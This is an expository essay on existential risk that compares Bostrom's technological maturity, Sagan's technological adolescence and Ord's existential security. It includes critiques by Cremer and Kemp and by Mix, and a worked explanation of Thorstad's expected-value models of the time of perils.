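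Bostrom uses "dismally" flawed to mean that humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly fix this later. In the example of the unconscious machines, the future might be rich and technologically advanced but contain nobody who could enjoy it. Flawed realization also includes futures that start well but are bound to degenerate. For instance, humanity might split into rival factions as it reaches maturity and lose its last chance to reunite, and war or wasteful competition would then erode its gains.

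In an earlier version of the scheme, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used "posthumanity" as the dividing line. He called the counterpart of permanent stagnation a "crunch", in which human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman. The newer version defines the line by what a civilization can do, so its members could in principle reach maturity and choose to stay human.

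### Capability without wisdom

A civilization doesn't have to be wise, kind or well governed to be technologically mature. Bostrom describes a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities that it doesn't use. He expects nearly everyone to agree that this would be a dismal failure, and he classifies it as a flawed realization.

Good intentions would not be enough either. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on what to ask for, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but turned out to be terrible. He therefore hopes that as its technology advances, humanity will also gain much better judgement and a much greater ability to coordinate, without its values becoming corrupted.

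In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom avoids the word "progress" for the growth of technology because it suggests that things are getting better. He also uses "technology" broadly, to include institutions and even the rules for running a meeting. By that definition, the most capable civilizations might have excellent methods for making joint decisions and still fail to use them, just as governments today sometimes ignore good advice.

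*Deep Utopia* mostly sets this problem aside. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), notes that the book focuses on the technology that might make utopia possible rather than on the political forces. The book therefore describes what humanity could do with technological maturity, but gives little reason to expect that humanity would do it.

### Will humanity invent everything it can?

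Bostrom offers the technological completion conjecture as a reason to expect maturity. According to this conjecture, if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

Bostrom thinks that decisions about research affect when a capability arrives much more than whether it ever does. If nobody funds research on a technology, people may gain the same capability by another route, or general advances in instruments and knowledge may eventually make the neglected technology possible to develop with very little effort.

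Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. First, some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. A plausible candidate would be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers can't build by trial and error or test in parts. A technology that only required a long series of manageable steps would not qualify, since people could complete them in time. Second, people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields.

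Technologies that societies have declined to build provide a partial test of Bostrom's conjecture. From 1958, American physicists worked on Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, the project ended in 1965, and nobody has flown such a craft. But the conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines, and engineers have found other ways to put heavy loads into space. Orion would be a counterexample only if it offered some important capability that no other technology could ever provide.

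Human cloning is a harder case because many governments have banned the capability itself. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no verified case of a cloned child. Research on animals has continued, and scientists in China cloned monkeys about two decades after Dolly. The bans seem to have prevented the cloning of people, but the knowledge required has kept growing, much as Bostrom would predict.

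Biological weapons show how a refusal can fail. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and an international treaty banned such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme. Ordinary medical research, including in countries that have no wish to make weapons, has since made many of the relevant techniques cheaper and more powerful.

None of these cases refutes the conjecture, but they don't give it much support either. The conjecture has no deadline, so a ban that has held for fifty years is compatible with someone eventually breaking it and with nobody ever doing so. The examples suggest that the technologies hardest to refuse permanently are those that many people want, or that become easier to develop as a by-product of other research. The conjecture is least convincing for a capability that is expensive, has no peaceful use and requires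 a large project of its own.

The conjecture applies only if research continues. Extinction would end research, and a world regime could stop it. Either would keep humanity from maturity without making the conjecture false, so someone can accept the conjecture and still think that humanity will probably never reach it. The conjecture also doesn't specify the order in which technologies arrive, which Bostrom thinks may affect the outcome. Delaying a weapon could be worthwhile even if someone will eventually build it, provided that a defence arrives first.

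### The rocket

If research continues, the conjecture implies that humanity will eventually leave its present condition by reaching technological maturity. Bostrom also argues that humanity is unlikely to stay in its present condition by repeatedly collapsing and recovering. The cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down world civilization every time but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to keep causing collapses even as circumstances changed and each new civilization tried to learn from earlier failures. If each cycle has a 10% chance of being the last, because humanity either reaches maturity or collapses permanently, the chance that the pattern continues for more than fifty cycles is only about 0.5%.

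Bostrom therefore calls the present human condition a "transitional state" and compares it to a rocket in flight. A rocket is fairly secure on the launch pad, where it could stand for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it, and in space, where it can travel without power for a very long time. In mid-air, it is burning fuel that will soon run out. The crew could make its condition more sustainable, in a narrow sense, by using just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel was gone. They would do better to burn fuel faster for a while and escape the Earth's gravity.

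Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. A policy that makes the present way of life last longer isn't necessarily good if it also makes humanity less likely to reach maturity safely. He says that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one, because gaining some capability before people have enough insight and coordination to handle it could be fatal. Engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but nobody knows how to solve the corresponding problem for humanity.

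The comparison shows that staying in a condition can be dangerous even if leaving it is also dangerous. But it assumes that humanity is in urgent danger now and that technological maturity would be safe, and each assumption needs separate evidence. A hovering rocket is certain to crash within minutes, whereas how long humanity would last at its present level of technology depends on the size of the risk. If humanity could stay at that level and face a steady risk of 0.1% a century, it would last another 100,000 years on average. That is short compared with the future Bostrom hopes for, but it is hardly an emergency. Physicists know why a rocket can coast through space without fuel, and anyone who expects maturity to be safe needs a comparable explanation of what would keep a mature civilization alive.

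### Why risk might be low after maturity

Bostrom gives several reasons to think subsequent ruination is improbable. Once humanity has many self-sufficient colonies in space, a disaster on one planet can't kill everyone. Fewer dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. A mature civilization would be superintelligent, or could take advice from superintelligent machines, so it would foresee dangers better. Its technology would also let it act against many of them.

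His final reason is that a mature civilization may be bound to degenerate unless it forms a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If so, any mature civilization that has avoided flawed realization must already be able to solve its coordination problems, and can use that ability against later dangers. This is a reason to expect successful civilizations to be safe, but it doesn't make success any more likely.

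Bostrom's way of classifying failures also makes the risk after maturity look lower. Suppose a mature civilization flourishes for a thousand years and then destroys itself in a war. If its divisions had made the war inevitable from the start, he would count this as a flawed realization. He counts ruin as subsequent ruination only if the starting conditions did not make it inevitable. He thinks the main danger of that kind may be an encounter with hostile outsiders, either extraterrestrials or, if our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs it. But the wars and rivalries that most people would worry about can still happen after maturity, so a forecast of humanity's safety has to include them.

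Technological risk might stop rising at maturity because few dangerous discoveries would remain. If humanity draws inventions from an urn that contains a few fatal ones, as Bostrom puts it, the danger of drawing a fatal one disappears once the urn is empty. However, the inventions already drawn are still available. According to the completion conjecture, a mature civilization would have every important capability that technology can provide, including the most destructive ones, so it could build more kinds of weapons than any civilization before it.

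A hypothetical example shows the difference between the risk of discovering dangerous technologies and the risk of living with them. Suppose humanity discovers one dangerous technology a century until it has found all twenty that exist. Each discovery has a 5% chance of causing an immediate catastrophe, because nobody understands the danger yet. Each technology then adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophic misuse in every later century. The total risk is about 7% in the century of the last discovery. It then falls to about 2% per century and stays there, so humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving another hundred centuries.

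If the chance of misuse were instead 0.001% per technology, the later risk would be about 0.02% a century, and humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving the same period. Discovery ends in both cases, so the difference in survival comes from how often people misuse the technologies they already have. The argument from exhausted discoveries gives no reason to expect that rate to be low.

Defences might lower existential risk at technological maturity. A mature civilization would have nearly the best defences that physics allows, as well as nearly the most destructive weapons, and it would have had time to study both. But it could no longer hope to invent a new defence, as people today can when they face a weapon they have no defence against. If a mature civilization has a weapon that no technical defence can stop, it will have to prevent anyone from using that weapon for as long as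 the civilization lasts.

Bostrom's definition also counts a civilization as mature if it could quickly invent whatever it lacks. A superintelligent civilization could therefore meet the definition while nearly all its dangerous discoveries were still ahead of it. It might then make them within a few years, much faster than any earlier civilization, so its most surprising period would begin rather than end when it reached maturity. Its intelligence might help it predict the dangers, but that would be a reason for safety other than technological maturity.

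### The objection from *Democratising Risk*

Some critics question whether humanity should aim for technological maturity. In the chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024; first version posted online in 2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's framework builds a contested ideal of the future into the study of catastrophe. They call this framework the techno-utopian approach and argue that it rests on three beliefs: that posthuman ways of living are worth exploring, that we should maximize the total well-being in the universe, and that we may sometimes have a duty to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

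Cremer and Kemp's most effective example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom would have to call this permanent stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, just like a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to treat the two futures as equally bad.

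Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to support the claim that these values are unusual. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The second survey covers people who joined a transhumanist organization, so it is weak evidence of how many other people would accept its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many would. They also overstate how demanding the framework is when they write that anything short of the full use of all available matter counts as failure. Bostrom counts a mature future as a flawed realization only if humanity achieves just a small part of the possible value.

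Bostrom's remarks on moral uncertainty suggest a reply. He admits that we may be confused about what is valuable, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it is sensible to keep our options open and make sure later generations have both the power to shape their future and the judgement to do it well. Maturity provides many options because it requires only that a civilization be able to use its technologies, not that it actually use them. People in a mature civilization could therefore choose a simple, equitable life on Earth, while permanently losing the chance of maturity would leave people with no other choice.

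The billion peaceful years would also end. Bostrom notes that the brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable after about that time, and a civilization that could not leave would then die out. Even someone with no interest in becoming posthuman therefore has a reason to want at least some of the technology Bostrom describes, if they value humanity's survival.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can keep humanity's options open without favoring some futures over others. They direct this criticism mainly at Ord, who proposes that humanity first make itself safe and only then reflect at length on its potential. They reply that we can't identify threats to our potential before we have some idea of what it is. Different good futures may also conflict, so protecting one can mean giving up another. For example, someone who hopes to overcome the limits of human biology may see a delay in new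 technology as a threat, while someone who fears the technology may see the delay as protection.

This criticism also applies to Bostrom, because gaining a capability can remove an option. Once people know how to make a devastating weapon cheaply, nobody can choose to live in a world where making one is impossible. The farmers who leave their powerful machines unused still have to trust their neighbours to do the same.

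Moral uncertainty is a strong reason to avoid losing the chance of maturity by accident or through oppression, but a weaker reason to regard every permanent refusal to pursue it as a catastrophe. Suppose a wise and well-informed humanity decided, after long reflection, never to develop certain powers. Bostrom says he defines stagnation purely descriptively, so this would count as stagnation however good the decision was. Yet his general definition of existential risk refers to the loss of potential for *desirable* development, and a future that people had good reason to prefer might involve no such loss. He partly allows for this by saying that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition, though most readers will take the word "catastrophe" to mean something bad.

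Cremer and Kemp also accuse the approach of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path that people largely can't change. Bostrom says that people can recognize how much technology shapes history without accepting any strong form of this belief. They could still think, for example, that if history ran again there might be no Industrial Revolution. But the completion conjecture implies that, as long as research continues, people can choose how and when technology develops much more easily than which capabilities they eventually reach.

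Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. This would make it easier for people with different values to agree on what they are trying to prevent. They could then ask whether the risk of extinction will fall, even if they haven't agreed that humanity should become technologically mature. Some of them might prefer a way of making humanity safe that stops well short of technological maturity.

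## How the two ideas differ

Sagan's technological adolescence and Bostrom's approach to technological maturity are defined by different measures, though people sometimes treat them as the same period. Sagan calls a civilization adolescent while its power exceeds its judgement in using that power. This period ends when judgement catches up, which could happen at many levels of technology. Bostrom looks only at how much a civilization can do, so his transition ends when capability nears its limit, whether or not anyone has become wiser. He treats whether it ended well as a separate question.

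### A gap and a level

The gap between a civilization's power and its wisdom can close and then open again. Suppose a civilization learns to live safely with nuclear weapons, and someone then discovers how to make a deadly virus at home. People's judgement has not worsened, but institutions that restrained a few governments may be useless against millions of individuals. By Sagan's standard, the civilization would be adolescent again. He wrote as if civilizations go through the stage once, and did not discuss relapses. A civilization at the limit of technology can't lose its maturity through a new invention, but it could in a collapse.

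The two definitions also differ in whether they include safety. If adolescence lasts until a civilization has learned to live safely with its power, then any civilization that has left adolescence is safe by definition. But a civilization might never leave adolescence, or might relapse after leaving. Bostrom defines maturity without mentioning safety, so his claim that risk would be low once a civilization reaches it could be false.

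Sagan never explained how to measure a civilization's judgement. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, suggests that it need not be the average of its members' judgement, because institutions can make a group behave better than the people in it. For example, individual scientists are biased and make mistakes, but the scientific community slowly corrects many of their errors. On this view, people could close Sagan's gap by building better institutions, without changing human nature.

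Bostrom also considers judgement, warning that insight, coordination and technology may have to grow in a particular order. Sagan worried about one bad order, in which power arrives before judgement, but Bostrom's scheme allows others. For instance, a world government might do lasting harm if people created it before they knew how to stop it from becoming a tyranny.

### Existential security

Toby Ord uses a third term, existential security, for safety itself rather than for a stage of technology or character. He defines it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". *What is existential security*, a commentary on his book, explains that the risk can stay above zero as long as its total over humanity's whole future remains small. Ord compares this total to a budget that every generation draws on and nobody can refill.

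In his example, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. Over all future centuries, these risks add up to 1% ÷ 0.1, or 10%, so the chance of ever suffering an existential catastrophe can't exceed 10%. The chance of avoiding one forever is about 90.5%. If the risk stayed at 1% instead, a catastrophe would come after 100 centuries on average.

Suppose two civilizations each face a 1% existential risk in the first century, after which the risk falls for one and stays at 1% for the other. They are equally likely to survive the first century, but only the one whose risk falls has existential security. Measuring today's risk alone therefore cannot show that humanity is secure.

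The commentary adds that a steady risk can also be acceptable if it is tiny and the future is finite. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years. The EA Forum's *Existential security* gives a simpler definition, "a stable state of negligible existential risk". This seems to exclude the early centuries of Ord's example, since few people would call a 1% risk negligible.

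Better judgement and technological maturity might both help produce existential security. Ord mentions that humanity may reach a "technological ceiling", after which new inventions would stop adding new risks. But he doesn't define security by either of them, so a civilization could be wise or technologically mature and still not be secure.

### Four hard cases

Four imaginary civilizations show how much the two ideas can differ. The table gives the most natural reading of each author, though none of them discussed all four cases directly.

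| Civilization | Is its adolescence over? (Sagan) | Is it mature? (Bostrom) | Is it existentially secure? (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and peaceful, but permanently stopped far below the maximum | Probably | No, it has stagnated | Depends on whether stopping destroyed its potential |
| Nearly maximal technology under a tyranny nobody can remove | Unclear | Yes, but probably flawed | No |
| Permanently safe, and still far from maturity | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
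| Nearly maximal technology, divided into armed rivals | No, unless lasting deterrence counts | Yes, but flawed if the division is bound to ruin it | Only if war is almost impossible |

The peaceful civilization that has stopped developing seems to have survived adolescence, since it controls the power it has. Sagan would have wanted it to keep enough technology to deflect asteroids, but he was uneasy about a civilization ceasing to develop. In his 1978 article, he hoped that a message from space might distinguish the paths that lead to stability and long life from those that lead to "stagnation or degeneration or disaster", though he didn't explain how a stable civilization differs from a stagnant one. He also suggested that mature civilizations might not wish to "pollute the cosmos", so he evidently didn't expect all of them to expand as far as they could.

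Bostrom would count this civilization as a case of permanent stagnation, just like the billion peaceful years in Cremer and Kemp's objection. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years in total. Bostrom estimates that the part of the universe humanity could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. The peaceful civilization would therefore have at most about one part in 10¹⁶ of the life that was possible. This will trouble only people who think a future with more good lives is better, as Bostrom assumes in making the estimate.

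His verdict also depends heavily on the word "permanently". He regards a delay of even several million years as "brief", so he would see little harm in a civilization that stopped for a million years and then resumed. The people living through the pause might be unable to tell whether it would ever end.

The tyranny with nearly maximal technology has completed Bostrom's transition. In a note, Bostrom warns that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone on Earth would create its own risk of flawed realization under a repressive regime. If nobody can remove the tyranny, the flaw is irremediable. Bostrom's definition also requires the flaw to be dismal, which depends on how much value the regime destroys. A regime that tortures most of its subjects clearly meets that condition. A regime that keeps them comfortable but forbids dissent is harder to classify, because people can't apply the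 definition to it until they decide what makes a future good.

Sagan did not consider such a regime. He expected a strict authority that limited knowledge to fall eventually, but he was imagining a society of simple farmers, whose rulers would lack the technology to make revolt impossible. Whether the regime would count as a survivor depends on which of his two descriptions is used. In his calculations, a survivor is any civilization that lasts, and a tyranny might last a very long time. Elsewhere he describes survivors as prudent enough to limit themselves, which is hard to say of people whose rulers leave them no choice.

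In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts getting "locked into a failed world with no way back" as an existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny might face almost no risk of extinction, but it would lack existential security because the catastrophe would already have happened. Sandberg likewise says that a singleton might be good at reducing risk and still be "a profoundly unvirtuous state".

A civilization that becomes permanently safe long before technological maturity has ended its adolescence. This is close to what Sagan hoped for, since he required no particular level of technology beyond what survival demands. It is also close to Ord's plan, in which safety comes before the long reflection.

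Bostrom would say that this safe civilization is still in transition. His rocket comparison suggests that a halfway state can't last, but this is a forecast, not part of his definition. He doesn't show that an intermediate civilization could never be safe, and since he considers a few million years a short delay, he could welcome a long, safe pause before maturity. He would object if people had become safe by giving up maturity for good. Anyone who assumes that the danger ends when maturity arrives overlooks that a civilization could be safe without being mature.

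The armed rivals have reached technological maturity but are still not safe. Bostrom thinks they are unlikely to fight forever, because a treaty or a conquest would probably end the wars at some point. But he adds that even without a war, the threat of one would waste resources on weapons and prevent useful cooperation. The rivals might also race to settle space and use up much of what they were competing for. He would call this a flawed realization only if the division was bound to ruin the civilization, so rivals who could still reunite or make a lasting treaty might yet have a good future.

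To Sagan, rivals who might destroy each other would still be adolescents, however advanced their weapons. It is harder to classify rivals who deter each other so well that they avoid war for a hundred million years, because his calculations would include them among the survivors. Sagan never said whether a civilization can leave adolescence through deterrence alone. Sandberg observes that mutually assured destruction can keep the peace, but he thinks a properly peaceful civilization defuses its conflicts without violence.

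### Humanity as a teenager

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill also compare humanity to an adolescent, mainly to make a moral point. Ord (2020) reasons in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that a typical species survives for around a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so on the scale of an 80-year life humanity would be 16. He finds the comparison apt because humanity is quickly growing stronger and more able to get itself into trouble, while it seizes short-term benefits and neglects long-term costs. But unlike a teenager with parents and teachers, humanity has no "caring guardian" to keep it away from dangers it doesn't yet understand.

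Ord uses the comparison to ask what humanity as a whole should do, as well as what each person or country should do. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Ord proposes looking for "civilizational virtues and vices", such as patience or its absence. He says these might matter morally in themselves or only help diagnose humanity's weaknesses.

In *What is longtermism?*, MacAskill (2022) compares humanity to a teenager, who has most of life still ahead and whose decisions can have lifelong effects. He is arguing for longtermism, which he bases on a strong moral reason to consider how our actions affect the huge numbers of people who may live in the future. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Time, the teenager "speeds round blind corners, drunk, without wearing a seat belt". He puts the chance that extinction or collapse ends civilization this century at 1% or more. That is much lower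 than Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, but MacAskill still considers running such a risk reckless.

A reviewer in The Philosopher objects to MacAskill treating humanity as one person. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life in turn, from prehistory to the end of time, so that caring for the future becomes a matter of self-interest. The reviewer calls this "only an allegory, not an argument". A teenager who drives drunk endangers her own later life as well as other people, whereas people who take risks with humanity's future mostly endanger people who haven't been born. Those future people may well have a claim on us, but showing that takes a moral argument, which the comparison with a teenager doesn't supply. Sandberg also notes that a patient civilization may have to give up quick improvements, which could leave people alive today worse off.

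Ord admits that humanity is "not a coherent agent", but points out that companies and countries are also full of disagreement and we still speak of their interests. That is a fair defence of talking about humanity's interests. However, companies and countries have directors or governments that can act for them, and humanity has nothing comparable, so some of what looks like immaturity may be a failure to coordinate. The leaders of two rival states could both be wise and patient and still build weapons because neither trusts the other.

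### Does a civilization grow up?

In 2025 Lucas Mix, a scholar of biology and theology, criticized the comparison of humanity to a growing child. A child follows an inherited program towards an adult form that we know in advance, so we can tell that something has gone wrong if the child never reaches it. Species branch in many directions as chance and local conditions favor different traits, with no set final form. Human history doesn't follow an inherited program either.

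Mix argues that Sagan treated the growth of individuals, the evolution of species and the history of societies as if all three followed the same upward path. Many nineteenth-century thinkers believed something similar, and some used the idea to rank whole peoples as more or less advanced. Biologists have since abandoned it. Mix adds that if species developed as individuals do, we should expect them to grow old and die too. That would conflict with Sagan's idea that survivors of adolescence might last for billions of years.

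Ord's arithmetic has the same problem. It subtracts humanity's 200,000 years from a natural lifespan of a million, leaving about 800,000, but a species' risk of extinction doesn't have to rise as it gets older. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall assumed a constant rate of extinction in their study of natural risk. At a constant rate, a species that lasts a million years on average can expect another million however old it already is, so humanity's 200,000 years would make it neither young nor old.

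Ord doesn't always use the same lifespan for humanity, either. In *The Precipice*, he considers the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will remain habitable, and the far longer time available beyond it, and places humanity in its "earliest infancy". If 500 million years were an 80-year life, humanity would be about twelve days old. Whether humanity is a teenager or a newborn depends on the lifespan chosen, and we can't infer from either age how dangerous the present is.

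Sagan knew that such comparisons have limits. In lectures in 1985, he remarked that people in the West had imposed the life cycle of a human or an animal on the whole cosmos, but he continued to use the image of adolescence.

Sagan's warning about self-destruction doesn't depend on the image of adolescence, however. Ord makes the same warning without it at the start of *The Precipice*, where he argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself, that its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all", and that the risk rises as the gap between them grows. People can dispute these historical claims with evidence, for instance by arguing that the ban on CFCs shows judgement growing faster than Ord allows. Mix's criticism doesn't affect this argument, but it is a much stronger objection to Sagan's belief that humanity is meant to grow up and settle the stars.

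Without the metaphor of adolescence, though, the argument gives less reason for hope. Teenagers become more careful partly because their brains mature, without anyone deciding that they should. Adolescence also lasts a fairly predictable number of years, and nearly everyone survives it. In rich countries, more than 99% of fifteen-year-olds live to be twenty. In Sagan's optimistic calculation, 99% of civilizations fail to reach maturity, so the metaphor may mislead people into thinking that growing up is the normal outcome.

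Nothing outside the metaphor of adolescence guarantees that the period will end well, or end at all. Ord calls the growing gap between humanity's power and its judgement "unsustainable" and expects that within the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its potential forever. That follows only if the risk keeps rising or is already very high. If power levelled off with judgement still slightly behind, humanity might live with a moderate risk for thousands of years without the gap ever closing.

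## Why the length of the dangerous period matters

If humanity could live with a moderate risk for thousands of years, we need to know how long the danger will last as well as how great it is. Suppose two people agree that existential risk is 20% this century. One expects it to fall to 0.01% per century after two centuries, while the other expects it to stay at 20% permanently. On a simple model, the first person should value cutting this century's risk by a tenth about 1,600 times as much as the second.

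The basic model is Toby Ord's, and Thomas Adamczewski explained it at greater length. Thorstad extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which he later revised as *High risk, low reward*. For the sake of argument, he accepts two views that many people who prioritize existential risk already hold. The first is that actions should be judged by their expected value, the average value of their possible results weighted by probability. The second is that a future with more good lives is better. He wants to show that these views don't have the implications those people think.

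### A risk that never changes

Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same existential risk, r. Suppose also that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. Since humanity's chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, the expected value of the future, including this century, is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

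Each term is the previous one multiplied by 1 − r, so the series adds up to its first term divided by 1 − (1 − r), which is r. At a risk of 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. If f is 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18%. The action raises humanity's chance of surviving this century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets this century, worth v, and then a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The value of the action is therefore:

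f × r × v/r = f × v

A 10% cut in this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is higher, the cut removes more of it, but humanity has less of a future to save. If the risk is 20% per century, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century, and survivors can expect five centuries, counting this one. If it is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survivors can expect fifty centuries.

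Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. Thorstad gives the example of an action that removes one trillionth of that risk. If eight billion people are alive throughout the century, the action is worth about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Comparing actions that remove a fixed fraction of the risk may be a mistake, since cutting a risk from 20% to 10% could be much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But if we compare actions that remove a fixed number of percentage points, they are worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

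Thorstad doubts that counting catastrophes other than extinction would make reducing the risk more important. He is probably right about catastrophes that leave survivors with lives worth living, because less is lost than in extinction. A cruel tyranny may be an exception. If each century under it were worse than nothing and it were unlikely to end, preventing it could be worth far more than v, even if a free civilization would have lasted only a few centuries.

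### A danger that ends

To represent the time of perils hypothesis, Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a lower level, s, for good. If humanity survives this century, it can expect two things of value. It gets this century and whatever part of the remaining dangerous period it survives, which is worth v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r. It also has a chance of (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries to a safe future, which is worth v(1 − s)/s. The same cut in this century's risk is now worth:

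f × r × v × [(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ)/r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s)/s]

The dangerous centuries never contribute more than f × v to the value of reducing risk, so any large value has to come from the safe future. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards, and a 10% cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If humanity survives this century, the two dangerous centuries are worth an expected 1.8v, and there is an 80% chance of reaching the safe future, which is worth 9,999v. The cut is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.2 × (1.8 + 0.8 × 9,999) × v, or about 160v.

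The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%. If the risk never fell, the cut would be worth 0.1v.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.10v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.10v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3.0v | 0.10v |

(Thorstad's text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his own table and formula give 16v at that level.)

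The dangerous period has to be short because each extra century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8. Humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries, about a 1% chance of surviving twenty, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty, at which point it hardly matters how safe the survivors would be. The later risk also has to be very low. If it is 1% a century, the safe future is worth only 99v, and the cut is worth only 1.6v even if the danger lasts just two centuries.

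Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of this year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive that period. The first should make a great effort to stay alive until Monday. The second is almost certain to die before the year ends whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

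The length of the dangerous period also determines whether a higher risk makes reducing it more or less valuable. If there are two dangerous centuries and the later risk is 0.01%, the 10% cut is worth about 20v when the risk is 2% and 160v when it is 20%. If there are twenty dangerous centuries, the value of the cut instead falls from about 14v to 3v. The part of the value that comes from the safe future is greatest when the risk per century, r, is 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. That is 50% for two centuries and 5% for twenty. Someone who believes that the danger is both great and brief can therefore consistently treat its size as a reason to act.

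### What Thorstad concludes

Thorstad challenges what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. He concludes that people who put the risk at around 20% can best defend this thesis by adopting the time of perils hypothesis, on which the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He writes in a blog post about *High risk, low reward* that without this hypothesis, people on both sides may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents", because insisting that the risk is high weakens the case for reducing it.

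He then examines three reasons to expect the danger to end (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds them all too weak. In 2022 he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the later version he says only that it is not well supported. This fits his evidence better, because refuting three arguments for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. He also leaves out the possibility that superintelligent AI will end the danger, which is the main reason some people expect it to end.

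*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023), a later report for the research group Rethink Priorities, examines a case for prioritizing existential risk that explicitly depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

Reducing existential risk may still be a good use of money. With eight billion people alive, 0.1v is 80 billion years of life. *Summary*, an online outline of a later paper by Thorstad, reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates its most effective programmes save a year of life for about $100. At that price, 80 billion years would cost $8 trillion, so a 10% cut in this century's risk would be better value than those programmes if it cost less than that, even if the risk never fell afterwards. Nobody knows what such a cut would cost. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worth their price for the sake of people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint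 that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. But he rejects the idea that the size of the future settles the comparison without considering the costs.

### If later centuries are worth more

The assumption that every century has the same value is the easiest to dispute, because later centuries may have more people, who live longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore calculates the value of the 10% cut if the risk stays constant and the value of a century grows. The tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first with linear growth, a hundred times as much with quadratic growth, and a thousand times as much with cubic growth.

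| Growth in value | Risk of 20% | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes the cut in risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is far larger on optimists' estimates of risk than on pessimists', because most of the extra value lies in centuries that humanity would probably not reach at 20% risk per century. A civilization would achieve roughly cubic growth if it spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, because the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad urges caution about assuming such growth. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and few societies would keep expanding in all directions for thousands of years. The expansion would also have to begin soon, because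 at 20% risk per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving the next ten centuries.

Exponential growth in the value of each century can outweigh any constant existential risk. If the risk is 20% a century, the expected value of the future is infinite if value grows forever by more than 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that growth can't continue forever. If world income per person, now about $12,000, kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 11,000 years.

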